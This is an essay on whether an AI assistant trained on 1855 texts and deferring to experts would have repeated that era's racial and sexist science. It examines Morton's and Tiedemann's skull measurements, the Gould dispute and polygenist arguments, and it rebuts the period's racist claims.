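# Deference to 1850s scientific and medical authority on race and sex, and its lessons for AI assistants

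## Deference to experts and the test of the 1850s

Suppose a reader in Boston in 1855 could ask an AI assistant whether science supports the equality of the races, and whether it supports admitting women to medical schools. Many eminent anatomists, naturalists and physicians taught that some races were inferior in intellect, and they could cite the Philadelphia physician Samuel George Morton, who had measured hundreds of skulls and ranked the races by average size of the brain case. Most medical professors held that women were unfit for the profession, and nearly all medical schools turned them away. Both views have since been rejected. An assistant that repeated what the best-credentialed experts of the day taught would have misled this reader on both questions, even though deferring to such experts gives good answers to most questions.

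Deference is taking a claim as true, or repeating it to a user as true, because recognised experts hold it, without weighing the evidence oneself. Much ordinary citing is not deference. An assistant that replies "most professors of anatomy believe this, and these people dispute it" is reporting an opinion. It defers when it drops the attribution and states the claim as fact. A deference rule is an instruction that specifies whose judgement an assistant adopts, on which questions and how firmly. Two examples are "state as fact whatever most medical professors teach" and "follow the astronomers on eclipses and nobody on politics".

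A credentialed expert is someone recognised as an authority in a field by a university, medical school, learned society or government. Expert consensus is agreement among most credentialed experts in a field at a given time. In the 1850s, the degree of consensus varied from claim to claim. Naturalists argued openly over whether the races shared one origin, but far fewer of them doubted that the races could be ranked by ability. A dissenter is anyone, with or without credentials, who rejected the prevailing expert claim.

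### Why deference is usually sensible

Experts know more about their subject than the people who consult them. They have seen more cases and read about earlier failures, and rivals in their field have an interest in catching their mistakes. Most people who reject expert opinion are wrong, if only because a question usually has many more wrong answers than right ones.

This held in the 1850s too. Physicians told parents to vaccinate their infants against smallpox, and in 1853 Parliament made it compulsory in England and Wales. A parent who trusted the objectors instead put a child's life at risk. Geologists taught that the earth was vastly older than the six thousand years or so that many clergymen took from Genesis. Regular physicians scorned homoeopaths for diluting their drugs until little or nothing remained, and they were right on that point, though the homoeopaths' patients avoided the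 bleeding and mercury that regular physicians used.

A hypothetical example shows why it is hard to improve on deference. Suppose that experts are right on 95 of every 100 questions on which somebody disputes them. An assistant that always repeats their answers makes five errors. A second assistant weighs the evidence itself and catches four of those five errors, but it also rejects one in ten of the experts' sound claims, so it makes ten or eleven errors. In general, overruling the experts reduces the number of errors only if more than half of the overrulings are correct, which is hard to achieve when experts rarely err.

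The count doesn't measure how much harm each error does. Defenders of slavery used the science of race, and medical schools used the science of sex to justify excluding women, so five errors of that kind could outweigh a larger number of harmless ones. The count is also based on the assumption that experts are equally reliable on every subject. If they are wrong more often on some kinds of question, and somebody can recognise those kinds in advance, deferring to them only on other questions may work better than either assistant's approach.

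### Who counted as an expert in 1855

Medical credentials in the 1850s guaranteed less training than the titles imply. The United States had about forty medical schools, and many were businesses whose professors lived on students' fees. The usual degree required two courses of lectures of about four months each, the second often a repeat of the first, and a nominal three-year apprenticeship to a practising doctor. Few schools required a college education first. Most states had repealed their licensing laws or no longer enforced them. Britain had many separate licensing bodies, and it had no single register of doctors until the Medical Act of 1858.

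Science outside medicine had even less formal structure. The word "scientist" was about twenty years old, few people earned a living by research, and many who studied human variation were physicians, because people learned anatomy at medical school. Researchers gained standing from a professorship, a collection of specimens and membership of learned societies such as the Royal Society in London, the Academy of Natural Sciences in Philadelphia and the American Association for the Advancement of Science, founded only in 1848. Existing members controlled who joined. Journals such as *The Lancet* and the *Boston Medical and Surgical Journal* spread researchers' findings, and an editor usually decided alone what to print. Governments also published official statistics. The United States census counted the insane by race, and its printed tables looked like neutral fact to readers who could not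 check the count.

Women and Black people, whose capacities were in dispute, could rarely enter these bodies. The Royal Society elected no woman as a fellow until 1945. The American Association elected the astronomer Maria Mitchell in 1850, but she was a rare exception. James McCune Smith, a Black New Yorker, earned his medical degree at Glasgow in 1837 after American colleges had refused him. This exclusion is a problem for any rule that counts credentialed opinion, because a poll of experts in 1855 on the abilities of women or Black people would have left out nearly all the women and Black people who had evidence to give, and their absence would have looked like agreement.

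Ethnology was the nineteenth-century study of human races, their origins and their supposed characters. Polygenism was the belief that the races had separate origins and were distinct species or kinds. Monogenism was the belief that all races share one origin and form one species, though many monogenists still ranked them. Ethnologists got their numerical data from craniometry, the measurement of skulls to compare groups of people.

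### The thought experiment

The assistant in the thought experiment can draw only on what was in print by the end of 1855. It faithfully follows a plainly worded rule from its makers on deferring to experts. Users ask it about race and sex, and also about subjects on which the decade's experts were right, such as vaccination. Present-day knowledge is used only to grade the answers. The best rule is the one that would have served those users best, by having the assistant tell them what was true or, where the evidence was weak or disputed, say so.

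Some experts of the 1850s clearly stood to gain from slavery and others did not, but a reader who trusted them may have been honest. A rule about deferring to experts has to work for that reader, whatever the experts' motives were.

Nobody could have built such a machine in 1855, but it is easy to picture one from how present-day ones work. A language model's makers first train it to predict the next word in a very large body of text. It gets its first beliefs from that text and, as Popular Science's *This AI thinks it’s the 1800s* explains, can only produce text based on what is in it. Its makers then train it further with written instructions, sample answers and people's ratings of its replies. This second stage shapes which of the views in the text the model states as its own and how firmly.

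A deference rule belongs to the second stage. The printed matter of 1855 included Morton's tables, along with speeches and pamphlets by people who rejected the conclusions others drew from the tables. No one person could have read all of it, but the assistant could. Because the text contains both sides, what the assistant presents to the user as fact depends on the deference rule.

The cut-off date has to be strict. Asking a present-day model to pretend it is 1855 is not enough, because a model that learned from modern text may carry modern knowledge and norms into the past however carefully one prompts it. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) warns of this problem. It accepts that training a model from scratch on old material would in principle avoid the problem, but objects that doing so is expensive. Several groups have since built such period-trained models,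 which learn only from text written before a fixed date.

### Where the idea comes from

Writers on AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems act on human intentions or values, have used the past in this way for more than twenty years. In the most common version, the makers of a powerful AI in the 1800s align it with their own values, and it then permits slavery.

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), an early source, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky complained that people who proposed moral principles for an AI never allowed for having chosen the wrong ones. He pointed out that slavery had once seemed normal and harmless, and that some common modern practice may look as bad to later generations. He wanted an AI instead to work out what humanity would wish for "if we knew more, thought faster" and had grown up further together. *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom and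 Yudkowsky, 2011) asks what would have happened if Archimedes had built a long-lasting artificial mind with the moral code of ancient Greece fixed inside it. *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a later post on the blog Overcoming Bias, quotes the philosopher William MacAskill's warning that advanced AI could let those in power lock in their values indefinitely, since software can be copied exactly and need never stop running.

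The case counts against aligning AI with a community's moral beliefs, a position that otherwise looks modest and safe. Gabriel's *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) observes that such alignment may be prudent, partly because it limits the scope for malicious use. But in much of the United States in 1855, the community's moral beliefs included the belief that slavery was right. *What do we want AI to align to?* (2025) makes the same argument using a language model with the values of a few hundred years ago, and concludes that nobody today would call it well aligned. *ProgressGym* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) applies the worry to systems already in use, which learn from the preferences of living people and so absorb the moral blind spots of the present and may reinforce them in their users.

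Writers agree less about what to do instead. Eric Schwitzgebel, in *Against the “Value Alignment” of Future Artificial Intelligence*, compares AI systems to children, whose values are often better than their parents', and would give the systems some freedom to develop their own. Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, also wants systems that consider moral arguments and sometimes change their priorities in response. But as Bostrom and Yudkowsky put it, the Greeks could not have improved their ethics by rolling dice, since most random changes would be folly. Likewise, an assistant that rejected a random tenth of what physicians taught in 1855 would have been about as likely to reject vaccination as the claim that women were inferior.

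Nearly all of this writing is about values, whereas the experts of the 1850s made factual claims, for example that one group's skulls had less capacity than another's, or that study damaged women's health. Because such claims can be checked, the 1850s are an easier test to work with than Archimedes. But the facts and values can't be fully separated. Whether to admit women to a medical school was partly a question of values, and even a true finding about the average woman would not have settled it for any particular applicant. A careful assistant could have explained this in 1855 without disputing any measurements.

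*Don't Be An Asch-Hole*, a 2014 post on the blog Slate Star Codex, addresses deference most directly. It imagines a pro-slavery white Southerner of the early 1800s coming to live in the present, where practically everyone thinks slavery is wrong. He might learn few new facts. People in the slaveholding era already knew that Frederick Douglass, the abolitionist who had escaped from slavery, was highly intelligent, and the author remarks that this changed nobody's mind. Yet the author cannot imagine the visitor staying pro-slavery for long, and wonders whether he would support slavery again after returning to his own time. An assistant designed to defer to consensus is in the visitor's position. Even with the same evidence, it would give one answer among the experts of 1855 and the opposite answer among today's.

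### The hindsight objection

Everyone now knows the answers to the reader's two questions, so the test may be too easy. The rule "Tell users that the races are equal" would have answered the first question correctly, but it is useless because only someone who already knew the answer could have written it.

Yudkowsky illustrated this problem in *Archimedes's Chronophone* (2007) with an imaginary telephone to Archimedes that transmits the caller's way of thinking instead of his words. Advice that is obvious to the caller comes out as something obvious to Archimedes. A caller who recommends votes for women is repeating what his own culture approves of, so Archimedes hears a recommendation that Greek culture approves of, rule by a virtuous tyrant. If the caller builds a case for a conclusion he already holds, Archimedes hears a Greek doing the same for the privileges of wealthy landowners.

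On such a telephone, "trust the scientific consensus" would reach Boston in 1855 as "trust Morton and the medical professors." One commenter on the post objected that the device fails even as science fiction, because nothing determines which ancient idea corresponds to which modern one. That seems right, but a candidate rule still has to be one that a person could state and apply without knowing which side would win. Bostrom and Yudkowsky set much the same condition when they ask what strategy we would want Archimedes to follow if we could not tell him what he was getting wrong.

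The 1850s are also a biased sample of expert judgment. People study the period because its experts failed so badly, and famous failures make experts look worse than they are. The assistant must therefore also answer questions about vaccination and the age of the earth. A rule fails if it protects readers from the experts' errors on race and sex but also leads the assistant to tell parents to distrust vaccinators.

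The objection still has some force. Anyone who looks for warning signs in the science of 1855, such as experts who stood to gain from their conclusions or who excluded the people they described, chooses those signs already knowing that the science was wrong. With enough freedom in the wording, someone can always find a rule that gets a handful of old cases right. A rule is less likely to have been fitted to those cases if it is short and has a justification unrelated to the 1850s, but it still might have been.

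## Skull measurement from Tiedemann to Morton, 1836–1849

An assistant asked in 1855 for scientific evidence on race would have found the most precise numbers in craniometry, the measurement of skulls. The German anatomist Friedrich Tiedemann, in *On the Brain of the Negro, Compared with That of the European* (1836), concluded from 248 skulls that Africans had brains as large as Europeans'. A few years later, Morton ranked the races by brain size. Yet the two men's figures were similar, and in both sets Caucasians had the largest average and Africans the smallest.

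Tiedemann and Morton both used the five races of the German naturalist Johann Friedrich Blumenbach: Caucasian, Mongolian, Malay, American (meaning Native American) and Ethiopian (meaning African). "Caucasian" included Hindus, Arabs and Egyptians as well as Europeans. They measured each skull's cranial capacity, the volume of the brain case, to estimate the size of the brain it had held.

### Millet, pepper and lead

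Tiedemann wanted to test the opinion of the naturalists Camper, Soemmerring and Cuvier that Africans stood below Europeans and closer to monkeys. He weighed each skull empty, filled it with dry millet seed through the large hole at its base, and weighed it again. The difference, in troy ounces of about 31 grams, was the weight of the seed. He printed the result for every skull and named the museum or owner that held it, so that anyone could check his measurements. He also dissected the brain of an African man named Honoré, who had died of smallpox at Liège, and found the same internal structure as in European brains.

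Morton measured skull volume directly, using a procedure his friend J. S. Phillips had invented. For *Crania Americana* (1839), he and an assistant filled skulls with seed, then poured the seed into a graduated cylinder and read off the cubic inches (described on the website Theories of Race). Morton later remembered the seed as white mustard, but Mitchell (2018), in *The fault in his seeds*, thinks it was white pepper, because peppercorns are still lodged in some of the skulls.

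Seed is light, uneven in size and easy to compress, so the amount that fit in a skull depended on how firmly someone packed it. Morton noticed that his results were inconsistent, and in 1841 he began again with lead shot an eighth of an inch across. He had also found errors in his assistant's figures, and from then on he did all the measuring himself. His *Observations on the Size of the Brain in Various Races and Families* (1849) covers 623 skulls. *The "Gould versus Morton" Debate* (2011), a blog post that reprints the introduction to his 1849 catalogue, includes his claim that repeated careful measurements of a 100-cubic-inch skull would never differ by a whole cubic inch.

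### Two readings of similar figures

| Race | Tiedemann 1836: skulls | Mean (oz) | Smallest (oz) | Largest (oz) | Morton 1839: skulls | Mean (cubic inches) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caucasian | 117 | 39.59 | 27.8 | 57.5 | 52 | 87 |
| American | 27 | 39.15 | 26.2 | 59.0 | 147 | 80 |
| Malay | 43 | 38.56 | 19.4 | 49.2 | 18 | 81 |
| Mongolian | 20 | 38.41 | 25.0 | 49.2 | 10 | 83 |
| Ethiopian | 41 | 37.17 | 25.0 | 54.3 | 29 | 78 |

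Mitchell calculated these averages from Tiedemann's lists; Tiedemann never worked them out himself. Mitchell gives 31.84 ounces as the smallest American skull, but Tiedemann's list has one of 26.2 from the Missouri country. Tiedemann's and Morton's rankings match only at the top and bottom, with the three middle races in opposite orders, though Mitchell finds the match remarkable. When Tiedemann enlarged his sample to 489 skulls in 1837, the Malay average fell just below the African one.

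Morton's printed table gave the American mean as 82. The correct figure, 80, appears on the previous page, and Morton changed the number by hand in copies of the book. The misprint moved Americans above Malays, but they were still between Caucasians and Africans.

Tiedemann based his argument on the range of skull capacities within each race. His largest African skull held more seed than all but one of his 117 Caucasian skulls, and he found large and small skulls in every race. He wrote of Africans that "neither anatomy nor physiology can justify our placing them beneath the Europeans" in morals or intellect. He also cited William Hamilton of Edinburgh, who had compared 15 African skulls with European ones and found the African skulls no smaller.

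Morton relied on average skull capacities. *Crania Americana* also gave the largest and smallest capacity for each race, but he gave them little weight. Mitchell notes that neither he nor Tiedemann justified his choice of statistic. Historians disagree about why Morton wanted the figures. Some think the table was an afterthought in a book about Native American skulls, while others think he was looking for evidence that the races were separate species. His descriptions of the races' minds nonetheless closely follow the order of their skull capacities. He ended his 1844 book on Egyptian skulls by remarking that the social position of Africans in antiquity was "the same that it now is, that of servants and slaves".

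Tiedemann had political views as well. In his paper to the Royal Society, he condemned the slave trade and praised Britain for abolishing slavery. Asking which of the two men was disinterested would have done little to help a reader choose between them.

### The gap against the spread

Because Tiedemann printed the measurement of every skull, anyone could have checked both readings. The gap between his Caucasian and African averages is 39.59 − 37.17 = 2.42 ounces, or about 6 per cent of the Caucasian figure. Skulls vary much more than that within each group. The standard deviation, roughly the typical distance of a skull from its own group's average, is about 4.7 ounces for the Africans and 4.6 for the Caucasians, so the gap is about half a standard deviation. Eleven of the 41 African skulls held more than the average Caucasian skull. If sizes follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen African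 skull would be larger than a randomly chosen Caucasian one about 36 times in 100, compared with 50 if the groups did not differ.

Both men claimed too much by this measure. Tiedemann wrote that the African brain case was "in general" no smaller, but overlapping ranges cannot rule out a difference in averages. Chance alone would rarely have produced a gap of 2.42 ounces if his skulls had been random samples of the two races, but he took whatever the museums had. A reader could learn almost nothing about any particular person from Morton's averages. In Tiedemann's data, whether a skull is African or Caucasian accounts for only about 5 per cent of the variation in size.

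The gap between the Caucasian and African averages in Morton's 1839 table is wider, at 9 cubic inches or about 10 per cent. But *Crania Americana* also describes two chiefs of the Araucanians, a people of Chile, who died in the same battle in 1835. Their skulls had capacities of 84.5 and 77 cubic inches, a difference nearly as large as the gap between the averages. Kaplan, Pigliucci and Banta (2015) calculated in *Gould on Morton, Redux* that the variance (the square of the standard deviation) among individual skulls in Morton's collection was 44 times the variance among his races.

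### From skull volume to social rank

To get from a measured skull to the conclusion that one race should serve another, a reader of Morton had to accept six claims.

1. The seed or shot gave the true capacity of the skull. For shot the evidence was good. For seed it was fair, with some large errors.
2. Capacity indicated the size of the brain. This was reasonable, because a living brain nearly fills its case.
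3. The skulls in the collection were typical of their races. Nobody had evidence for this.
4. Any difference between the averages was inborn, and did not come from diet, climate or body size. Nobody had tested it.
5. Larger brains made for better minds. The evidence came from a few extreme cases.
6. A people with better minds on average was entitled to rule the others. No measurement of skulls could have shown this.

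On the fifth claim, Tiedemann agreed with his opponents. He wrote that brain size and intellect had "undoubtedly a very close connexion". His evidence was that Cuvier's brain had weighed over four and a half troy pounds, more than any he had weighed himself, and that the brains of two adults with severe intellectual disability had weighed less than two pounds each. We can't infer much about ordinary people from such extreme cases. Modern brain-imaging studies find a weak correlation between brain volume and test scores within populations, but a correlation among individuals doesn't show why the averages of two groups differ.

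Tiedemann shared the premise that size meant intellect, so his case for equality depended on the averages being equal, and critics could check this by calculating them from his data. In 1838 Andrew Combe, a phrenologist (phrenologists believed that the shape of the head revealed character), used Tiedemann's own measurements to attack the "fallacy" of his comparison. By 1855, the best-known measurements in favour of equality had therefore already been challenged in print.

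Rejecting the premise would have been better, and readers could have found grounds for doing so in Morton's own *Crania Americana*, without knowing Tiedemann's work. Morton ranked the Toltecan nations, which he said included the Peruvians and Mexicans, highest of all Native Americans. Yet the Peruvians had some of the smallest skulls in his collection. Eight skulls from a cave near Steubenville, Ohio, averaged over 85 cubic inches, close to the Caucasian mean, and Morton had "little doubt" that they belonged to "savage tribes". In this comparison, the people he judged more civilised had the smaller skulls.

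### Body size, sex and the choice of skulls

A comparison between groups is confounded when they also differ in something else that affects the result. The most obvious problem, as Mitchell says in Penn Today's *A new take on the 19th-century skull collection of Samuel Morton* (2018), is that bigger people have bigger brains and Morton recorded nothing about body size. Lewis, DeGusta and colleagues (2011), in *The Mismeasure of Science*, note that cranial capacity also varies largely with climate, and that Native American peoples, who lived at almost every latitude, cover the full range of averages found in the world.

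Tiedemann's list shows how much the sex of the skulls could matter. His 77 European men average about 41.3 ounces and his 12 European women about 35.3. Two samples from this one population, one 70 per cent men and the other 30 per cent, would therefore differ by about 2.4 ounces on average, as much as the whole gap he found between Caucasians and Africans. Sex does not explain that gap, because women's skulls were scarce in both groups. Nobody can tell whether it explains Morton's gaps, because it is hard to sex a skull and those who tried went partly by its size. Lewis and colleagues argue that Morton therefore could not have used sex to rig his averages. That clears him of cheating, but differing proportions of men and women may still have skewed his results.

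The choice of peoples within a race mattered even more, so the racial gap depended on which skulls collectors had happened to bring home. Among the men in Tiedemann's tables, the Europeans average 41.3 ounces, the Africans 37.8, and the Asians he classed as Caucasian only 36.1. If the museums had owned two Asian "Caucasian" skulls for every European one, the Caucasian and African men would have had the same average.

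In 1849 Morton declined to give a mean for the Caucasian race because his Hindu and Egyptian skulls far outnumbered the Germanic and Celtic ones. (Lewis and colleagues list 92 cubic inches for his Caucasians of that year, which can only cover part of the race.) He wrote that a fair comparison would also need to include the "small-brained" peoples of the African group in the right proportion. Although he had just said he couldn't make such a comparison, he estimated that it would show about 87 cubic inches for Caucasians and at most 78, "perhaps even" 75, for Africans. The figures of 87 and 78 reproduced the nine-cubic-inch gap of 1839.

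Morton was less careful about Native Americans. He printed a mean of 79 cubic inches for them, below the 83 of his African group. Of the Native American skulls, 155 were Peruvian. Lewis and colleagues argue that the number of Peruvians did not affect the mean, because Morton averaged three subgroups. Kaplan and colleagues observe that the small-headed Peruvians still counted towards the American mean, while the small-headed Hindus did not count towards a Caucasian one.

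### The modern dispute over Morton's measurements

Morton's tables had early critics, including Hamilton in 1850, but few people remembered the tables by the twentieth century. In a 1978 article in *Science*, the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould accused Morton of unconscious bias, a charge he repeated in *The Mismeasure of Man* (1981). Gould compared Morton's averages from seed with those from shot, which he trusted because shot does not compress. On his reconstruction, the switch to shot raised the African average by 5.4 cubic inches, the Native American by 2.2 and the Caucasian by only 1.8. Careless packing should have affected all races alike, so Gould suspected that Morton, without meaning to, had filled African skulls lightly and pressed extra seed into Caucasian ones.

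J. S. Michael remeasured many of the skulls in 1988 and found Morton's figures accurate. In a larger study, Lewis and colleagues remeasured 308 of the 670 skulls for which Morton had published a capacity. Only 7 of his shot measurements were significantly off. The errors did not favour Caucasians, and his three largest overestimates included two skulls he had classed as African. The team concluded that Morton had not manipulated his data.

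Lewis and colleagues also found mistakes in Gould's arithmetic. Gould had claimed that a proper analysis of Morton's shot data left no notable differences between the races, with averages from 83 to 86 cubic inches and Caucasians at 85. The Caucasian average should have been 87. He got his Native American average of 86 by leaving out every skull that Morton had not also measured with seed, a restriction he did not apply to other races. With those skulls included, the average falls to about 83. Gould's choices made the averages look closer than they were, and Lewis and colleagues suggest that he was more biased than Morton.

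Weisberg and Paul (2016), in *Morton, Gould, and Bias*, objected to this defence of Morton because Gould had accepted the shot measurements from the start. His charge concerned the seed measurements, and showing that the shot was accurate cannot test it. Their objection seems plainly right. The journal invited Lewis's team to respond, but they declined, saying their original paper covered the issues.

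Kaplan and colleagues had already tested whether random error in measuring with seed could have produced Gould's pattern. Gould had identified 18 African skulls that Morton remeasured, so Kaplan's team repeatedly drew 18 skulls at random from the Native American ones that Morton had measured with both seed and shot. The average rose by more than 5 cubic inches in far fewer than 1 per cent of the draws, so bias remained possible. But the team did not think Gould's averages were any better than Morton's. People had sent Morton skulls from graves, caves and battlefields, and no way of averaging them could yield a sound estimate for a race. The team called the argument about the right average misguided.

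Mitchell found handwritten seed measurements in Morton's own copy of his 1840 catalogue, which made it possible to compare seed and shot directly for 42 more skulls. When Morton switched from seed to shot, the average measurement rose by 3.4 cubic inches for the 22 Caucasian skulls and by 1.9 for the 5 African skulls, the opposite of what Gould's theory predicts. Mitchell suggests that Gould's pattern could have arisen without any bias, because the seed and shot averages came from different sets of skulls. Morton had borrowed many of the 1839 skulls and never remeasured them, so Gould was comparing 29 African skulls measured with seed to only 18 measured with shot.

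Five skulls are very few, however, and the borrowed skulls can explain the low seed average only if they were much smaller than the others. If Gould picked out the right 18 skulls and each gained 1.9 cubic inches, the other 11 must have averaged about 72 when measured with seed, some nine cubic inches less than the 18, to bring the African average down to 78. That is possible if Morton's friends happened to lend him small skulls, but Gould had considered the idea and thought it far-fetched. Mitchell grants that Gould's claim "may yet stand", because most of the African seed measurements are still missing.

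Both sides accept that Morton's shot measurements were accurate. Nobody has settled whether he or his assistant packed the seed unevenly in 1839. The answer would have mattered little to a reader in 1855, because even perfect measurements would have supported only the first of the six claims needed to infer social rank from a skull. An assistant that vouched for Morton's conclusions because he had measured carefully would have misled its users, even if every capacity it quoted was correct. It could have given them the capacities and added that nobody had shown what these implied about intellect.

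More measuring is unlikely to settle the question of the seed, because the answer depends on missing notes. The skulls went to the Penn Museum in Philadelphia in 1966. In 2021 the museum apologised for its possession of them and promised to return or bury remains where it could. In early 2024 it laid 19 Black Philadelphians from Morton's collection to rest at Eden Cemetery, outside the city.

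## Separate-origins ethnology and its scientific opponents, 1847–1859

Average skull sizes could not show whether the races had separate origins, since two groups can differ in average size and still share ancestors. Morton and his allies therefore argued for polygenism using evidence from animal breeding, Egyptian tomb paintings and the geography of wildlife. Naturalists who believed in a single origin disputed each point. The dispute was about origins rather than equality. Some monogenists were as sure as Morton that Africans were inferior, and some defended slavery.

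### What hybrids could prove

Many naturalists followed an old rule that two animals belong to one species if they can breed together and their young can breed in turn. People of all races have fertile children together, so by this rule mankind is one species. Morton set out to refute the rule. In *Additional Observations on Hybridity in Animals* (1850), he recalled that he could find no collection of the known cases of hybrids, so he had made his own, which he published in 1847 as *Hybridity in Animals and Plants*.

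He drew six propositions from these cases and repeated them in his *Letter to the Rev. John Bachman* (1850). He held that some wild animals produce hybrids, and that animals of different species, and even of different genera (the next group up), sometimes have fertile young. In his view, domestication brings out this capacity but does not create it, and the animals that adapt best to domestic life have the most of it. He concluded that fertile young cannot show that their parents belong to one species, and that the fertility of unions between human races therefore "constitutes, in itself, no proof" that mankind is one species.

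Morton's best case was an experiment by the eighteenth-century French naturalist Buffon, who mated a dog with a she-wolf and bred their descendants together. Every pairing produced a litter, down to a fourth generation. Buffon stopped only because he was tired of keeping ordinary dogs away from the animals. Other cases were weaker. Morton admitted that a report of South American wild cats breeding with house cats was hearsay, but he would not give up a supposed cross between a cat and a marten.

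Morton was right that fertile young do not prove their parents belong to one species. Coyotes and wolves, for example, have fertile young together. But his point only removed an argument for one human species, and gave no reason to believe in several. Morton also sorted hybrids into four degrees, starting with those that are always sterile. He put the human races in the fourth, where animals "distinct in their origin" interbreed almost without limit. Nobody could tell this degree from ordinary breeding within one species by watching the animals breed. Morton defined a species as "a primordial organic form", one that had existed from the beginning, so to show that two races were separate species, he first had to show that they had separate origins, which was the question in dispute.

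Even Buffon's experiment was doubtful evidence. John Bachman, a Lutheran pastor in Charleston, South Carolina, and a leading zoologist, had examined domestic animals and their wild relatives with naturalists in Europe. He reported in *The Doctrine of the Unity of the Human Race* (1850) that most of these naturalists thought the dog descended from the common wolf. If so, Buffon had crossed two varieties of one species. Geneticists have since confirmed that dogs descend from wolves.

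Josiah Nott, a surgeon in Mobile, Alabama, argued that people of mixed Black and white descent were less fertile and shorter-lived. In a passage reprinted on the website Mixed Race Studies, he based this on questioning women of mixed descent on his medical rounds, which had left a conviction "indelibly fixed" in his mind. He also wrote that white or other men had fathered as many of the women's children as their husbands had, which makes it hard to see what these families could show about marriages between people of mixed descent. No birth rate could have counted against both Morton and Nott, because Morton could say that fertility proved nothing if such families flourished, and Nott could say that the races were separate species if they died out.

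### The Egyptian monuments

Ancient Egyptian artists painted Black and white people who look about as different as they do today. In *The Diversity of Origin of the Human Races* (1850), Louis Agassiz, a Swiss naturalist and Harvard professor, used this to argue that five thousand years had not changed the races, so neither time nor climate could have produced them. He added that the French anatomist Cuvier had compared animals preserved in Egypt with living ones and found no difference.

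The paintings were a difficulty for readers who took dates from the Bible. The usual chronology put Noah's Flood at 2348 BC. Anyone who accepted that date and believed that all living people descended from Noah's family had to suppose that the races formed within a few centuries and then barely changed for four thousand years.

This difficulty goes away if mankind is much older, as Morton believed. In his letter to Bachman, he included among established truths that people have existed for "thousands of centuries". In that much time, the races could have formed slowly from one stock, and five thousand years without visible change would not be surprising. Morton also quoted the English physician James Cowles Prichard, the most learned of the monogenists, as saying that nobody could know how many thousands of years had passed before Abraham. The Egyptian argument therefore worked against a literal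 reading of Genesis, but not against Prichard's position.

Bachman instead replied that a type could last without having existed from the beginning. Breeds of cattle and varieties of vegetables had arisen within single species and then stayed the same for as long as people kept them from mixing.

Nott thought the differences between human types were so obvious that they hardly needed measuring. The historian Marianne Sommer (2024), in *Prichard's Third Edition of Researches (1836–47)*, quotes his remark that an anatomist could tell the types apart as easily as a schoolboy tells turkeys from peacocks. But greyhounds and bulldogs are also easy to tell apart, and they belong to one species. Armstrong-Fumero (2014), in *Even the Most Careless Observer*, finds that Morton too relied more on looking than on numbers. Morton sorted skulls into types by eye before he calculated averages, and sometimes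 set the figures aside when they disagreed with what he saw.

### Agassiz's zoological provinces

Agassiz had the most original argument. Naturalists divided the world into large zoological or botanical provinces, each with its own animals and plants, and Agassiz claimed that the native races fitted the same boundaries. He placed one race in the treeless Arctic, another in the Mongolian province, and others in the Malay islands, Australia, the Cape of Good Hope, and Africa south of the Atlas mountains. He believed that God had created the animals where they now live, so he argued that it was inconsistent to suppose that people alone had spread from one centre and then happened to change along the same boundaries.

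He also argued that climate could not have produced the races, because the southern tips of Africa and South America had much the same conditions as southern Australia, yet their peoples differed greatly. He denied that mankind had begun with one couple: "Men must have originated in nations, as the bees have originated in swarms."

Unlike Nott, who called the races separate species, Agassiz accepted that mankind might be one species, but he denied that members of a species must share ancestors. Identical brook trout lived in unconnected waters in the Pyrenees, the Alps, Norway and Britain, so he concluded that the species had arisen separately in each place. He thought it ludicrous that floods or birds might have carried fish eggs so far.

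The match between races and provinces depended on which people he counted. He left out the "historical" nations, which included most of the white race, and any tribe known to have migrated. These were the people most likely to break the pattern. The pattern still failed in America, where he himself classed all Native Americans south of the Arctic as a single race, although the jungles of Brazil and the forests of New England have very different animals.

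Agassiz had earlier used the same facts about animals to reach the opposite conclusion about people. Gould quotes him writing in 1845, before he moved to America, that animals form distinct species in different provinces while man is "one and the same species" over the whole globe. He took this unity as a mark of human superiority. By 1854 he was arguing that all nations probably had independent origins, as quoted in Thompson's *Origin and Distribution of Mankind* (1862).

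Agassiz said his inquiry had nothing to do with politics, but he ended his article by insisting that naturalists must settle the "relative rank" of the races. He called Africans submissive and imitative, and wrote that people would manage the affairs of the "colored races" better if they did not treat those races as equals. He gave no measurements. His evidence was that Africa had produced no civilisation he recognised. Even if Africa had produced none, that would not show that the cause was inborn.

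### *Types of Mankind* and its readers

After Morton died in 1851, Nott and George Gliddon, a former American consul in Cairo who lectured on Egypt, obtained Morton's papers and built *Types of Mankind* (1854) around them. The book has more than 700 pages, 360 woodcuts, and an essay by Agassiz on his provinces. Nott argued that the races were separate species, each with its own place of origin, and that nearly all progress had come from Caucasians.

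The book was openly political. According to Sommer, Nott's introduction presented the new science as an answer to philanthropic arguments against slavery. Nott boasted that Morton's volumes had helped an American secretary of state defend slavery in negotiations with Britain over the annexation of Texas. Sommer also calls the book "rather confused". Gliddon filled much of it with a study of which peoples the writers of Genesis had known, and most of the pictures reproduce works of art. The book added few new measurements to those Morton had already published.

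The book sold well for an expensive work. The publisher, Lippincott, signed up subscribers in advance and printed their names at the back. It reached a second edition within the year. An 1855 printing also carries the name of a London firm, and more printings followed in 1857 and 1860. Theories of Race counts nine editions by 1900 and argues that no other single text did more to present race to the general public as a scientific subject. But editions vary in size, and subscribers bought the book before reading it, so we can't tell from these figures how many readers the authors convinced.

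Frederick Douglass attacked the book in a speech the same year. Many clergymen objected that it contradicted the Bible, but not all of the religious critics argued from scripture. The Princeton theologian Charles Hodge, in *The Unity of Mankind* (1859), praised a new defence of a single origin because its author treated the question purely as one of natural history. Hodge already shared that author's conclusion, so his praise is poor evidence of what naturalists thought.

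### The scientific case for one species

Prichard, who died in 1848, had spent decades on the question. The third edition of his *Researches into the Physical History of Mankind* fills five volumes, published between 1836 and 1847. His main argument was that human groups overlap. He held that every feature other anatomists called characteristic of Africans also appeared in other groups, and he denied that the races differed consistently in cranial capacity. He described three main forms of skull but, as Sommer explains, connected them with ways of life, from hunting through herding to settled civilisation. He trusted languages more than bones for tracing ancestry. He considered the question settled because all peoples had the same kind of mind.

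Tiedemann's skulls had shown that the overlap was real, but the link between skulls and ways of life was a guess. Languages were also an uncertain guide, because a people can adopt its neighbours' speech. Agassiz objected that similar vocal organs naturally produce similar sounds, and that nobody thinks one species of thrush learned its song from another. His objection does not explain why distant languages share whole sets of words and grammatical endings.

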